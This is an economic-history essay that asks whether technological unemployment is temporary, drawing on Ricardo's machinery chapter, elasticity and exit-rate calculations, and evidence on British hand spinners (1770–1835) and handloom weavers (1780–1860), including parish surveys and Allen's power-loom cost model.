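# Is technological unemployment temporary? Evidence from the mechanisation of farming and textiles

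## What technological unemployment is and how historians measure it

Technological unemployment is joblessness, or a loss of paid work, caused by technology that does a task with less labour. The best-documented cases come from textiles and farming. From about 1770 spinning machines took over work that British women had done at home, and over the next two centuries power looms, threshing machines, tractors and mechanical cotton pickers removed most of the hand labour from weaving, threshing, ploughing and picking. These economies later employed more people at higher wages, which economists often cite as a reason not to fear new machines. That outcome doesn't show how long it took for new work to replace the old, or whether the people who lost the old work got any of the new work.

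Technological unemployment is different from displacement and underemployment. Displacement is the loss of a particular job or task to a machine, whether or not the worker finds another. Underemployment means having some work but less than one wants, often only in certain seasons. A woman who spins all winter and weeds fields in summer can lose half her income when a machine takes over the spinning, without ever being out of work for a whole year.

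### Temporary for whom?

The economist John Maynard Keynes made the term "technological unemployment" famous. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) called it a "new disease" that arises when people discover ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". His separate forecast of a fifteen-hour week a century later was about people becoming rich enough to want less work. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, point out that the American economist Sumner Slichter had already used the phrase in a magazine article in February 1928. Slichter expected the problem to be permanent.

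Keynes's definition improves on later ones by including the pace of change. The same invention might cause no unemployment if it spreads over sixty years and a great deal if it spreads over ten. But the definition does not specify who has to find the new uses for labour, or where. New work in Manchester counts as a new use even if no one in a Suffolk village can take the job.

Economists have mostly left the term "technological unemployment" vague. Küsters and Schneider read 133 articles that use it in twelve leading economics journals. Of these, 97 state or imply that technological unemployment can happen, and only 4 deny it. Yet 85 of the articles don't define it, 95 don't indicate how long it lasts, and 67 don't indicate whether it affects individuals, occupations or whole economies, so the apparent agreement may not mean much. If weavers lose their trade while the national unemployment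 rate stays flat, one economist can report that technological unemployment occurred and another, using the same figures, that it did not. Küsters and Schneider recommend that anyone using the term specify a scale and a duration. This matters most for the word "temporary", which could describe at least four different things.

For a displaced worker, unemployment is temporary if he finds comparable work while he is still young enough to do it. The economist Joseph Schumpeter remarked in 1939 that a loss of employment that looks temporary in the statistics is often permanent for the worker, and that if he does find a new job, it may be less skilled or less secure.

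Most hand trades never recovered, so unemployment in those occupations ended only when the last workers had retired, died or moved to other work. If a trade shrinks slowly enough, it can disappear without putting anyone out of work.

Local unemployment falls when new work arrives or when surplus workers leave, so a fall does not by itself show that a district has replaced the lost jobs.

For the whole economy, "temporary" usually means that the unemployment rate returns to its old level and wages begin to rise with output. That can happen while the other three are still in trouble. If a weaver of sixty dies without having found work and a boy of fourteen starts in an engineering shop, the unemployment rate falls even though no displaced worker has found a new job.

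### Why the jobs might come back, and why they might not

Economists argued about technological unemployment for more than a century before they had the term. Jean-Baptiste Say, a French economist with experience of the cotton industry, conceded in a treatise first published in 1803 that machines hurt the workers they replace, but he thought the harm was temporary. Küsters and Schneider set out his reasons. Machines take time to build and adopt, so a government has time to put people to work on canals and roads. Building, installing and maintaining the machines also takes labour. Above all, machine-made goods are cheaper, so people can buy more of them and have money left for other things. Economists call such processes compensation. Later writers add that owners invest their larger profits and that new products create new kinds of work.

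None of these mechanisms directs new jobs to the people who lost the old ones. Karl Marx argued that displaced workers have skills that are no longer in demand and enter a labour market that is already crowded.

David Ricardo, the most influential English economist of Say's time, at first thought that machinery would benefit workers in general. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he explained his earlier reasoning with an example about stockings. If machinery lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, and people want only twice as many, some of the workers must leave the trade. But the capital that paid them still exists, and its owner wants a return on it, so he will hire labour to make something else. Workers in general will gain because goods are cheaper.

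In 1821 Ricardo retracted this view in a chapter added to the book's third edition. He now believed that substituting machines for labour was "often very injurious" to workers. He gave the example of a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays workers. In a year the workers produce food and necessaries worth £15,000. The capitalist consumes £2,000 as profit and has £13,000 for the next year's wages. Then one year he sets half his men to build a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 but only £7,500 of food and necessaries. After he takes his usual £2,000, £5,500 is left to employ labour the following year. His capital and profit are unchanged, but his wage fund has fallen by 58 percent.

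So the employer has good reason to build the machine even though it shrinks total output, and the workers' complaint, in Ricardo's words, "is not founded on prejudice and error". The harm depends on how the machine is funded. In the example, it absorbs the stock that used to feed the workers. Had the capitalist paid for it out of new savings, the £13,000 would have survived. Ricardo wrote that his example supposed a machine that people suddenly discover and use everywhere, whereas real discoveries are gradual and mostly affect how new savings are invested. He also expected cheaper goods to help capitalists save more and, in time, rehire, and he opposed discouraging machinery because the capital would go abroad.

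Within a decade other economists were narrowing the argument. Senior argued in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) that machinery could lower wages generally in only two cases: when labour that would have produced goods for workers is used to build machines instead, and when the machine consumes more of the workers' goods than it produces. Ricardo had already described something close to the second case, a farmer who feeds horses with what used to feed fifty men. Historians still dispute what changed Ricardo's mind. Possible influences include the writings of the economist John Barton and of his friend Thomas Malthus, and his service on a parliamentary committee on poor relief, where he heard how power looms were affecting weavers.

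This example shows that mass displacement can happen in a competitive economy where everyone acts sensibly. How likely it is depends on quantities that the example fixes by assumption.

### Two calculations

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by one percent. It largely settles whether a trade that mechanises ends up with more workers or fewer. Write A for output per worker and ε for the elasticity. If the price falls in step with productivity, so that doubling A halves the price, the quantity sold grows as A^ε. The number of workers needed is that quantity divided by A:

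employment ∝ A^ε ÷ A = A^(ε − 1)

If productivity doubles, the number of jobs in the trade is multiplied by 1.41 when the elasticity of demand is 1.5 and by 0.71 when it is 0.5. The number stays the same when the elasticity is exactly 1. By the same formula, if the price of Ricardo's stockings fell to a quarter and sales doubled, the elasticity was 0.5 and half the stocking workers were no longer needed.

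The formula rests on strong assumptions. It holds the elasticity constant however cheap the good becomes, keeps hours per worker fixed, and ignores growth in population, incomes and exports, any of which could raise sales even if the price didn't change. It also assumes that customers receive all the savings from reduced labour as lower prices. In a 1940 analysis reproduced by Küsters and Schneider, Hans Staehle divided this process into four parts: how fast a device cuts labour needs, how far this lowers production costs, how far lower costs lower prices, and how strongly demand responds. If costs or prices fall too little, employment can fall even where the formula predicts a rise. Suppose wages are half of all costs and other costs per unit stay the same. Doubling productivity then cuts the price by only a quarter. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by 54 percent, but each worker produces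 twice as much, so employment falls to 0.77 of its old level, whereas the simple formula gives a rise to 1.41.

The formula also counts hand workers and machine workers in a single total, which matters for almost every historical case. Elastic demand can lead mills to hire many new workers while the hand workers lose their livelihoods.

For people already in an occupation, the useful measure is the exit rate, the share who retire, die or leave by choice each year. If nobody new joins, an occupation can shrink at that rate without any dismissals. At 3 percent a year, it halves in about 23 years. The American labour economist Ewan Clague relied on this reasoning in 1935 when he predicted that "the surplus of older workers will be eliminated by age and death" (quoted in Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015, *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*).

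With an elasticity of 0.5 and productivity growing by 6 percent a year, jobs fall by a little under 3 percent a year. Ordinary exits of 3 percent a year absorb the whole decline, provided young people go into other work. If productivity grows by 15 percent a year instead, jobs halve in a decade, while the same exit rate leaves 74 of every 100 original workers in the trade, with work for only 50. A machine that causes no unemployment when it spreads slowly can therefore leave about a third of the remaining workers surplus when it spreads quickly, even if its final effect on employment is the same.

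Actual exit rates vary. A trade without recruits grows older and so loses people faster, and members leave sooner when other work pays well. The calculation also counts someone who quits because his pay has halved as leaving "by choice", even though the machine pushed him out. Young people may also keep joining a declining trade because their village offers nothing better, which would make the surplus larger than calculated.

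### The optimistic reading of the record

Mokyr and colleagues accept that machines can cause unemployment in theory, but deny that this happened on a large scale during the Industrial Revolution. They argue that the machine-breaking riots had many causes, including low wages, disputes with employers and, in the farm riots of 1830, resentment of cheap Irish labour. Workers' leaders also complained of long hours in the mills, which would be surprising if work was scarce. Machines could replace only some human activities, and they raised demand for other workers, such as mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New products then created whole sectors that economists of the time had not foreseen.

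Mokyr and colleagues call the transition "by and large a one-generation affair", but they acknowledge that it caused hardship. Cottage industry, in which families worked at home for merchants who paid by the piece, suffered badly, and the incomes of most of these workers fell while factory wages rose. They add that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the gains in productivity.

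These two concessions are larger than the headline suggests. By this account, the children of displaced weavers could work in the mills or train as engineers and telegraph operators, so the family and the economy recovered but the weaver did not. The claim that recovery took one generation also relies on a study of weavers' families in Lancashire, the county with the cotton mills. Districts that lost home work without gaining factories may have fared worse. The argument from long hours is weaker still, because the people who complained of long hours in the mills had jobs there.

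The main counterexample is hand spinning, which had employed about 8 percent of the British population. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, uses it to challenge Joel Mokyr, and argues that historians overlooked the job losses partly because the workers were women and no one had compiled the numbers. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, take a middle position. They argue that over two centuries technology created more jobs than it destroyed, but left some workers with long spells of unemployment or worthless skills, and possibly some places and families with lasting disadvantages.

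Mokyr's optimism depends on the pace of change. In a 2025 Marketplace interview, *Nobel winner Mokyr on innovation, AI and humans messing things up*, he said that past change was slow enough for institutions to adjust, but that they would fall behind if change were very quick.

### Measuring it without unemployment statistics

No government published a national unemployment rate while Britain was mechanising its textiles, so historians have to reconstruct how much work was available from documents written for other purposes.

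Parish surveys are the most direct of these methods. Schneider draws on more than 200 qualitative sources but relies mainly on three large ones: the tours of the agricultural writer Arthur Young around 1770, Frederick Eden's 1797 study of the poor, and the replies of 1,563 parishes to the Poor Law Commission, which investigated poor relief, in 1834. He classifies women's work in each place as available, seasonal, irregular or absent. Because Young and the Commission covered different sets of villages, he also compares only the places that appear in both, so that changes in the sample cannot affect the results. The surveys show where work had disappeared, but Schneider acknowledges that they cannot be used to count the unemployed. People's views about idleness may also have influenced their answers to an inquiry into poor relief.

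Censuses provide head counts, but often only after mechanisation was under way. Schneider subtracts the number of factory jobs in the 1851 census from an estimate of the number of hand spinners in 1770, and treats the difference as the number who needed other work. This is an upper limit on how many were left unemployed, since some of them certainly found other work. Censuses are also poor at recording the work of people who combined several part-time jobs, which was how most women earned money.

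Piece rates, the pay per pound of yarn or length of cloth, can show losses that head counts miss. Merchants rarely dismissed home workers formally. They paid less for each piece or sent fewer pieces, so a worker could stay at the loom for longer hours and earn less. The economist Alvin Hansen argued in 1932 that sufficiently flexible wages would make technological unemployment impossible. If Hansen was right, the harm would appear mainly as lower pay, and counts of people out of work would miss most of it. To estimate living standards from piece rates, historians must also estimate how much a worker produced in a week and what food and rent cost.

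With figures for many places, a historian can compare those that adopted a machine early with those that adopted it late or never. But farmers may buy machines precisely where labourers are already leaving, and a simple comparison would then wrongly attribute the existing shortage of workers to the machine. Historians can address this with an instrumental variable, an outside factor such as soil type that makes adoption more likely in some places and affects employment only through adoption. They then test whether employment varies with the part of adoption that soil type predicts. If soil also affects employment in another way, for example by influencing which crops are grown and so how much winter labour is needed, the estimate is wrong, and no statistical test can fully rule that out.

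All of these methods describe places or trades. To learn what became of displaced workers, researchers find the same person in two censuses by name, age and birthplace, and compare his occupation and address ten or more years apart. Schneider and Vipond see much of the field's promise in large historical datasets and the computing power to use them, because only a long run of records covers a whole working life. Linking records in this way misses people who died, emigrated or had common names, and most women who married between the two censuses and took a new surname. It therefore works worst for trades done mostly by women, such as hand spinning.

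## Hand spinning in Britain, 1770–1835

Until the 1760s British workers spun all their yarn by hand. The spinners, nearly all women and children, used a wheel to twist fibres of wool, flax or cotton while drawing them out into a thread with their fingers. The work was so slow that, according to the economic historian Joyce Burnette, it could take as many as ten spinners to supply one handloom weaver.

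Most hand spinners worked at home for a merchant who supplied the fibre, collected the yarn and paid them by the pound. They had work only when the merchant had fibre to hand out. Humphries and Schneider's *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019) uses the cashbook of one such merchant, Thomas Griggs of Essex, who paid 69 named spinners between August 1758 and March 1759. One of them, Widow Watson, brought back 63 pounds of yarn in 32 weeks, always one or two pounds at a time, with a break around Christmas.

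Women spun most in winter, when farms had little work for them, and left their wheels to help with the harvest. Humphries and Schneider found that the great majority earned 3 to 4 pence a day, when a male farm labourer earned perhaps 10. But the historian Craig Muldrew, whose estimates they discuss, calculated that spinners' earnings often made up more than a third of a poor family's income, and that over a million women and children were spinning by 1750.

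### The spinning machines

Three inventions of the 1760s and 1770s ended this way of working. James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, invented the spinning jenny, which let one person spin several threads at once by hand. Richard Arkwright's water frame ran on water power, so it needed a mill beside a river. Samuel Crompton's mule let spinners make finer yarn by machine. The first mules had 20 to 30 spindles and fitted into a cottage, but during the 1780s mechanics built hand-driven mules with as many as 130.

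Hand spinners lost work in cotton first, because it was the easiest fibre to spin by machine, and later in wool and flax. The jenny caused much of the loss in wool. It was cheap and needed neither water nor steam, so employers could set up several in a workshop and supervise the spinners there. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, treats this as the most socially important step in the mechanisation of the cloth trade. In a 1794 text reproduced by Fordham University, an observer wrote that 20 girls at wool-spinning machines did the work of 2,000 women and children. The claim is plausible, since Schneider estimates that spinning productivity rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830.

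For the number of spinners to stay the same, then, people would have had to buy a hundred times as much yarn. They bought far more as it became cheaper, and for some decades this gave handloom weavers plenty of work. But Humphries and Schneider argue that demand grew too little in the short run to save the spinners' jobs. Those who kept their work earned less. In *After the great inventions*, Maw (2021) reproduces estimates of the value that spinning added to raw cotton, out of which hand spinners had to be paid. This value fell sharply between the late 1780s and the early 1800s and again in the 1820s.

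The new mills did hire women and children, and in the 1790s they paid about twice what hand spinners had earned on average over the century. But there were far fewer of these jobs than there had been in hand spinning, and they were not where most hand spinners lived. The early mills stood beside rivers in the Peak District and south-west Lancashire, often in isolated spots. They offered little work for men, so a farm labourer's family that moved to a mill risked losing his wage. Some owners filled their mills with orphans from the poorhouse, who had no family to consider. When steam power later let owners build in towns, spinning work became even more concentrated.

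Workers destroyed some of the machines in the 1770s. In 1780 a pamphleteer proposed taxing them because they replaced labour. Schneider thinks this may be the first proposal for an automation tax. Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire that year but took no action.

### The size of the loss

Schneider's 2026 article in *Past & Present* is the most thorough attempt to measure what followed. He estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8 percent of the British population, spun by hand around 1770. By the 1851 census, the factory jobs created directly by the new machines employed less than 1 percent of the population, and men and boys held more than half of those jobs. About 7.5 percent of the population would therefore have needed other work.

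The gap is nearly as wide in numbers of people as in shares, even though the population had more than doubled in the meantime, to about 21 million. One percent of 21 million is 210,000, and women and girls held fewer than half of those jobs. That is about 100,000 at most, compared with the 700,000 who had spun by hand.

The 700,000 is uncertain, since nobody counted spinners at the time. Historians estimate the number by dividing the fibre Britain produced and imported by the amount one spinner could process. An earlier estimate of this kind by Schneider was 1.18 to 1.38 million for the 1770s. In 2018 Humphries and Schneider thought Britain might have needed more than 500,000 spinners by 1750 if all worked full time, and part-time work would raise the number. Schneider's working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), estimated that spinning employed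 up to 20 percent of women and children, or over 10 percent of the population. The published figure of 8 percent is therefore cautious. Even 500,000 would be five times the number of women and girls in the 1851 factory jobs.

Schneider compares parish surveys of the work available to women. Around 1770 Arthur Young found plenty of work for women almost everywhere he reported on, and spinning in more than half of those places. In 1797 Frederick Eden found only a handful of places where women's work was scarce or seasonal. By contrast, of the 1,563 parishes that replied to the Poor Law Commission in 1834, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women, 19 percent reported seasonal work, and 14 percent reported none. Some parishes reported both little or irregular work and seasonal work, so the share with some kind of shortage was between about a half and two-thirds.

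The same change appears in the places covered by both Young's tours and the 1834 replies. Around 1770, only one of these places had little or irregular work for women, and more than 40 percent had spinning. By 1834, none reported spinning, half reported little or irregular work for women, and more than a fifth reported seasonal work. That fits the loss of a job women had done mainly in winter.

### Other causes of the shortage

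Although the Commission asked about women's work in general and not about what had become of spinning, a number of parishes brought it up anyway. But several other causes could have produced the same replies.

The parishes that replied in 1834 may not be typical. Only about one in ten of the roughly 15,000 parishes in England and Wales answered, and those with heavy spending on poor relief had more reason to do so. If they did reply more often, the percentages overstate the national shortage of work. Matching doesn't remove this bias, because a parish had to reply in 1834 to enter the comparison. It does show that the shortage in these parishes was new, since Young had found work in nearly all of them. How far the shortage extended to the other nine-tenths of parishes is much less certain.

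The farm depression is a more serious rival explanation. Grain prices fell after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815, and farmers in the arable counties cut back on labour. In the same decades, men lost winter work to threshing machines, and those without work competed for jobs that women might have done. The depression is harder to dismiss because Eden found little sign of a shortage in his 1797 survey, when machines had been spinning cotton for over twenty years. Most of the deterioration that Schneider measures must have come later, in a period that includes the depression.

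But the complaints began well before 1815. Writers on the farming of Gloucestershire in 1807 and Devon in 1808 described how machinery had left the rural poor without work. Eden also covered fewer places than Young, and much of the change in wool and flax had not yet happened when he wrote. The depression probably deepened a shortage of work that the machines had already started, and the 1834 percentages include the effects of both, which no one has separated.

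*The Industrial Revolution* attributes women and children's loss of their usual work to a shortage of raw wool in the 1790s as well as to the decline of spinning. The wool trade was also leaving some districts. In the eastern counties, rates for spinning had fallen to 4 pence a day from 7 or 8 pence forty years earlier, and some spinners there would have lost work even without the jenny. Relocation alone would have given the work to women elsewhere, but by the 1830s factories had taken over spinning entirely.

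Population growth made unemployment worse, since Britain had nearly twice as many people in 1831 as in 1770 and many more women needed work. But it is a weak alternative to mechanisation as an explanation, because hand spinning had employed a growing share of the population throughout the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, as merchants took the work into new areas, including more of the Scottish Highlands. Villages lost the trade that had been absorbing extra workers just as the number of those workers was growing.

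Some scholars have argued that women left paid work because they preferred housework or leisure, but the parish replies are strong evidence against this for the 1830s. The respondents described a lack of work, and they lived among ratepayers who paid for poor relief and would have been quick to complain about women who refused a job. The respondents may have exaggerated, since a lack of jobs also excused a high relief bill, but exaggeration would not explain why spinning had vanished from every matched parish.

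Humphries and Schneider (2021), in *Gender Equality, Growth, and How a Technological Trap Destroyed Female Work*, use the loss of spinning to explain the male-breadwinner family, in which a husband earns the income and his wife does unpaid work at home. They point out that spinning disappeared before men's earnings had risen much, so families came to depend on a man's wage that often could not support them. Many needed parish relief. This account differs from the usual explanation, in which men's wages rose and wives could afford to give up paid work, and from that of some feminist historians, who blame institutions that shut women out.

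Schneider adds that women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s, and thinks the loss of spinning was "likely" an important reason. The machines plausibly began the decline, but it is much harder to show that they were still holding women's employment down 150 years later, after so much change in law, schooling and family size.

### The dispute over spinners' wages

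How much each woman lost depends on how much she had worked and earned, which historians have disputed as part of a debate over why Britain industrialised first. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that it did so because its labour was expensive compared with capital and fuel, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing. He included hand spinners in this argument and estimated that their earnings peaked at 12 pence a day in the early 1770s, just when the machines appeared.

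Humphries and Schneider checked this using more than 2,500 observations of spinners' earnings, mostly from account books. They found that wages were low and rose only slightly before the inventions, and that spinners were slower than historians had assumed. Eden put a single woman's output at about a pound of yarn a day, or six pounds a week, but in records of actual output, 2.5 pounds a week was closer to the norm.

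Allen (2018), in *Spinning their wheels*, replied that the earnings figures are of little use because nobody knows how many hours the women worked, so their hourly wage could have been high. He also objected that the output figures came mainly from schools and charities, which selected people because they were unproductive. He argued that a hard-working young woman could spin a pound of yarn and earn 8 pence in a full day, but that most women spun part-time, for the equivalent of about 100 full days a year.

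Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing the Thread*, answered that many spinners worked full time whenever they had fibre and no other work, and that Allen's spinner gave up income she badly needed. They noted that he had dropped the 12-pence figure without explanation. In a longer version, *Wages at the Wheel* (2019), they concluded that this figure most likely came from a single observation by Arthur Young. They also cited records Thomas Jefferson kept of enslaved women spinning on his plantation. Even under close supervision, these women averaged only about half a pound of cotton a day, but nearly a pound of short wool.

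Allen is right that the hours are unknown, and this weakens any claim about hourly pay. His point about charity spinners is less damaging, because Griggs was a commercial merchant and his spinners averaged 3.4 pounds a week, more than the charity spinners of the period but far below six.

The disagreement over daily output and pay makes little difference to the estimated size of the loss. Allen's spinner works 100 full days a year, spinning a pound of yarn a day for 8 pence, so she produces 100 pounds of yarn and earns 800 pence. Suppose the spinner whom Humphries and Schneider describe works 250 days a year, the figure Allen uses for all of a woman's work. At 2.5 pounds per six-day week and 3 to 4 pence a day, she produces 104 pounds and earns 750 to 1,000 pence. Dividing the same supply of fibre by either annual output gives nearly the same number of spinners, each of whom lost roughly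 £3 to £4 a year.

The accounts of Allen and of Humphries and Schneider differ on how much of a spinner's time the machines left empty, and whether she would have wanted to fill it. Allen thinks she had a target income and stopped spinning once she reached it. If so, she was less desperate for work than Humphries and Schneider suggest, and it is a little easier to believe that women left by choice. But a woman who wanted only 100 days of spinning a year still lost work she wanted.

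### Fifty years for a village, less for a spinner

Schneider's working paper dates the damage to women and their households from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s, about fifty years. The end date is just the date of the last big survey, so the shortage may have lasted longer. Because surveys were taken only around 1770, in 1797 and in 1834, it is impossible to tell when the loss occurred in most parishes, or whether the wartime demand for labour brought some relief in between.

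These fifty years apply to places rather than to individual women. A woman who was 20 in 1780 was 74 by 1834, so many of the women described in the replies to the Commission had never earned a living by spinning. They were the daughters and granddaughters of spinners, and had grown up in villages that had already lost their winter work.

If 3 percent of spinners left the trade each year and no one joined, 47 percent of the original spinners would still have been in it after 25 years and 16 percent after 60. Where cotton machines spread within a couple of decades, many women must have lost their work in middle age. Where hand spinning of wool or flax lasted longer, more of the older spinners could have kept spinning for the rest of their working lives, though for falling pay, and the loss of work would have fallen mainly on girls who would otherwise have learned to spin.

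That division is only a calculation, because no source follows individual women. Griggs's cashbook names 69 spinners but ends in 1759, the census did not collect names nationally until 1841, and the parish replies treat women as a group. So nobody can say how many former spinners went into mills, became servants, took up other work at home or lived on relief. Schneider finds in a working paper that the effect on family incomes was probably unequal, depending on who was in the household and what other work the district offered. A widow like Watson had no husband's wage, so she would have had much more to lose than a labourer's wife who spun in the evenings.

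## Handloom weavers in Britain, 1780–1860

Cheap machine-spun yarn put hand spinners out of work but created jobs for weavers, who still made cloth by hand. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that the number of cotton handloom weavers in Britain rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. In the early nineteenth century about one British man in ten wove cotton.

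A loom holds lengthwise threads, the warp, under tension while a shuttle carries the cross thread, the weft, back and forth between them. Each pass of the shuttle is called a pick. Most weavers worked at home for a manufacturer, on similar terms to the spinners. Allen estimates that a good weaver made 100 picks a minute while the shuttle was moving, but spent about a third of his time setting up and mending broken threads, so he averaged 65. In a 47.5-hour week he made about 61 yards of medium-quality cloth.

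In 1768 a Manchester weaver earned about 70 percent of a building labourer's wage. Allen calculates that between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned on average 93 percent more than they would have at that ratio, or about a third more than a building labourer. His remark that weavers in this "golden age" earned double or triple a labourer's pay can therefore be true only for the best years, or in comparison with worse-paid labourers. The gains were uneven. According to the older history *Lancashire Cotton Industry*, muslin weavers around 1793 delivered their work in top boots and ruffled shirts, and some took a coach. In the same year a chronicler in Oldham wrote that weavers of fustian, a coarse cloth that was easy to learn to weave, could hardly earn enough for necessities.

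### Why a slow power loom was worth using

Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew little about machinery, built the first power loom after a dinner conversation in 1784. He spent about £30,000 on improving it and never made a profit from it. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful design in 1802. His loom averaged 35 picks a minute, little more than half the speed of a good hand weaver.

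A factory owner could still make money with the power loom, because he could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hire women to tend it for less than a hand weaver earned. He also had the dressing machine, which Thomas Johnson, another Stockport man, invented in 1803. It coated the warp threads with the flour paste they needed to withstand the strain of weaving, before the warp went on the loom. Weavers no longer had to stop to do this, and one weaver with an assistant could run two looms.

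Allen builds a cost model to find how fast a power loom had to be to undercut hand weaving. He models a steam-powered mill with 100 looms, using average prices for 1800–17 and mill costs from a 1977 dissertation by the economic historian John Lyons. The mill weaves "printer's cloth" in 29-yard pieces, each of which takes 87,696 picks.

A handwoven piece sold for about 300 pence. The yarn cost 189 pence, and the remaining 111 covered the manufacturer's costs and income and the weaver's pay. A power-loom mill paid the same for yarn, plus wages, coal, flour, interest and wear on the machines. Many of these weekly costs did not depend on output, so the cost of a piece fell as the looms ran faster. With the dressing machine, the cost fell to 300 pence at 33 picks a minute, and Horrocks's loom, which ran at 35, was just fast enough. Without the dressing machine, a piece from his loom would have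 cost 320 pence, and Allen estimates that the loom would have needed another seven years of improvement to become profitable.

Allen then estimates what would have happened without the boom in weavers' pay. If weavers had continued to earn 70 percent of a building labourer's wage, a handwoven piece would have sold for 245 pence. To match that price, a power loom would have needed to run at about 70 picks a minute with the dressing machine, or 80 without it. Power looms reached 70 only shortly before Richard Roberts patented a faster design in 1822. By this estimate, high pay made the power loom worth using nearly twenty years earlier.

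Allen treats the close match between 33 and 35 as evidence for the model. But it is only one match, and it depends on assumptions such as a 15 percent return on capital and machines that last ten years. The thin margin fits the loom's slow start, since Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813. Allen's stronger suggestion, that the power loom might never have appeared without the golden age, is harder to accept because Cartwright spent a fortune on his loom in the late 1780s, when by Allen's own account weavers earned no more than labourers.

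The Ulster linen industry is Allen's best supporting case. Power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, and Ulster manufacturers had access to British machines and markets. Yet in the 1840s, when power looms did almost all of Britain's cotton weaving, Ulster manufacturers still used hand weavers because they cost about a shilling (12 pence) a day. After the famine of the 1840s killed many people and drove many others to emigrate, wages rose in the 1850s and manufacturers began buying power looms. The famine may not be the whole explanation. Linen yarn stretches less than cotton, and Allen cites another historian's argument that manufacturers also had to wait for further technical adjustments. But if low wages did delay the power loom, Irish weavers kept their work longer only because they were poorer.

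### Pay fell before the machines spread

Weavers' pay began to fall long before their numbers did. Commissioners who investigated the trade in and after 1839 found that pay had fallen since 1815 to between a third and a half of its former level, with the deepest cuts in 1816, 1817, 1826 and 1829. *Lancashire Cotton Industry* estimates that pay had already fallen by 30 to 50 percent in the fifteen years before 1815, and that the total fall was 60 to 80 percent.

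According to figures given to a parliamentary committee in 1835, the pay for weaving would buy 281 pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat in 1797–1804, 131 pounds in 1811–18 and 83 pounds in 1832–34. These figures describe one of the worst-hit parts of the trade, but *Lancashire Cotton Industry* suggests they held roughly for much of it.

By these figures, about three-quarters of the loss had happened by 1811–18. Power looms wove about 1 percent of British cotton cloth in 1812 and 10 percent in 1820, too little to explain such a fall. Wartime food prices account for some of it, and overcrowding in the trade probably accounts for more. Turner's *The Decline of the Handloom Weaver* describes how high pay drew so many people into weaving the easier cloths that merchants could cut rates, and how merchants also undercut one another.

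These cuts were severe because merchants paid for weaving out of what remained of the cloth price after the yarn and the manufacturer's costs. In Allen's model, an 18 percent fall in the price, from 300 to 245 pence, removes the weaver's entire premium, which was nearly half his pay.

Some of the decline in weavers' wages after 1800 was the end of a boom and might have happened without any new machine, because a trade that people can learn quickly does not usually keep a premium over other work for long. But by the middle of the century handloom weavers earned only a quarter to a third of a building labourer's wage, compared with 70 percent before the boom. Power looms are the most likely reason for that further fall. They wove more than half of all cotton cloth by 1832, and each improvement in their speed lowered the price that handwoven cloth had to match.

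These pressures combined in the slump of 1825–27. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* estimates that handloom weavers were 40 percent of the population of east Lancashire, and that between half and three-quarters of them had too little work or none. Those with work earned 5 to 8 shillings a week, down from as much as 23 at the start of the century, while bread and cheese doubled in price. Over four days in April 1826, crowds went from mill to mill breaking power looms, but took care not to harm people or other property.

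### Petitions and inquiries

By 1826 weavers had been appealing to Parliament for years. Cotton workers asked for a minimum wage in 1811 but did not get one. Two years later Parliament repealed the Elizabethan law that let magistrates fix wages. *The labouring classes in early industrial England, 1750-1850* notes that the law had long gone unenforced, though workers still believed in it. In the 1820s the government refused relief, arguing that employers would respond by cutting wages further. A committee on emigration suggested helping weavers who also farmed to settle overseas, since they knew how to work land.

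The inquiry of 1834–35 came closest to producing a law. One of its members, the cotton manufacturer John Fielden, proposed a bill to enforce a minimum wage. He described weavers who slept on straw, dressed in rags and worked up to 16 hours a day, and who nevertheless "for the most part, have full employment". The commissioners of 1839, who were more sceptical, confirmed the details, but Parliament never passed the bill. By Allen's logic, a minimum wage would have raised the earnings of weavers who kept their work. It would also have raised the price of handwoven cloth and made power looms more profitable, as high pay had done around 1800, giving manufacturers a reason to replace weavers sooner.

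Fielden's remark about full employment fits Alvin Hansen's argument about flexible wages. Outside the slumps, a count of people without work in the early 1830s would have shown few signs of trouble in hand weaving.

### The exit-rate test

The fall in the number of weavers came later and was much faster. The table gives Allen's estimates and the average yearly change calculated from them.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Share of cloth woven by power | Yearly change in weavers since previous date |
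|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | | | |
| 1792 | 95,000 | | | +8% |
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% | +5% |
| 1812 | 208,000 | 2,400 | 1% | +2% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% | +2% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% | −0.5% |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 108,894 | 71% | −6% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% | −11% |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 249,627 | 97% | −6% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% | −14% |

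Between 1820 and 1835 the number of handloom weavers fell by about 1.6 percent a year, which is slower than an ordinary exit rate of 3 percent. If 3 percent of the weavers of 1820 had left each year, about 152,000 would have remained in 1835, but Britain had 188,000. So at least 36,000 people must have taken up hand weaving in those fifteen years, while pay was collapsing. With no new entrants, weavers would have had to leave at only 1.6 percent a year, which would mean an average of about sixty years at the loom.

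The number of weavers fell much faster in the next decade, by about 11 percent a year from 1835 to 1845. If age, death and ordinary job changes had removed 3 percent of weavers a year and no one had joined the trade, 139,000 of the 1835 weavers would still have been weaving in 1845. The actual number was 60,000. The other 79,000, more than two-fifths of the 1835 workforce, left earlier than they would have for those reasons. Even if the normal exit rate was 5 percent, more than 50,000 left early, and any recruits would make that number larger.

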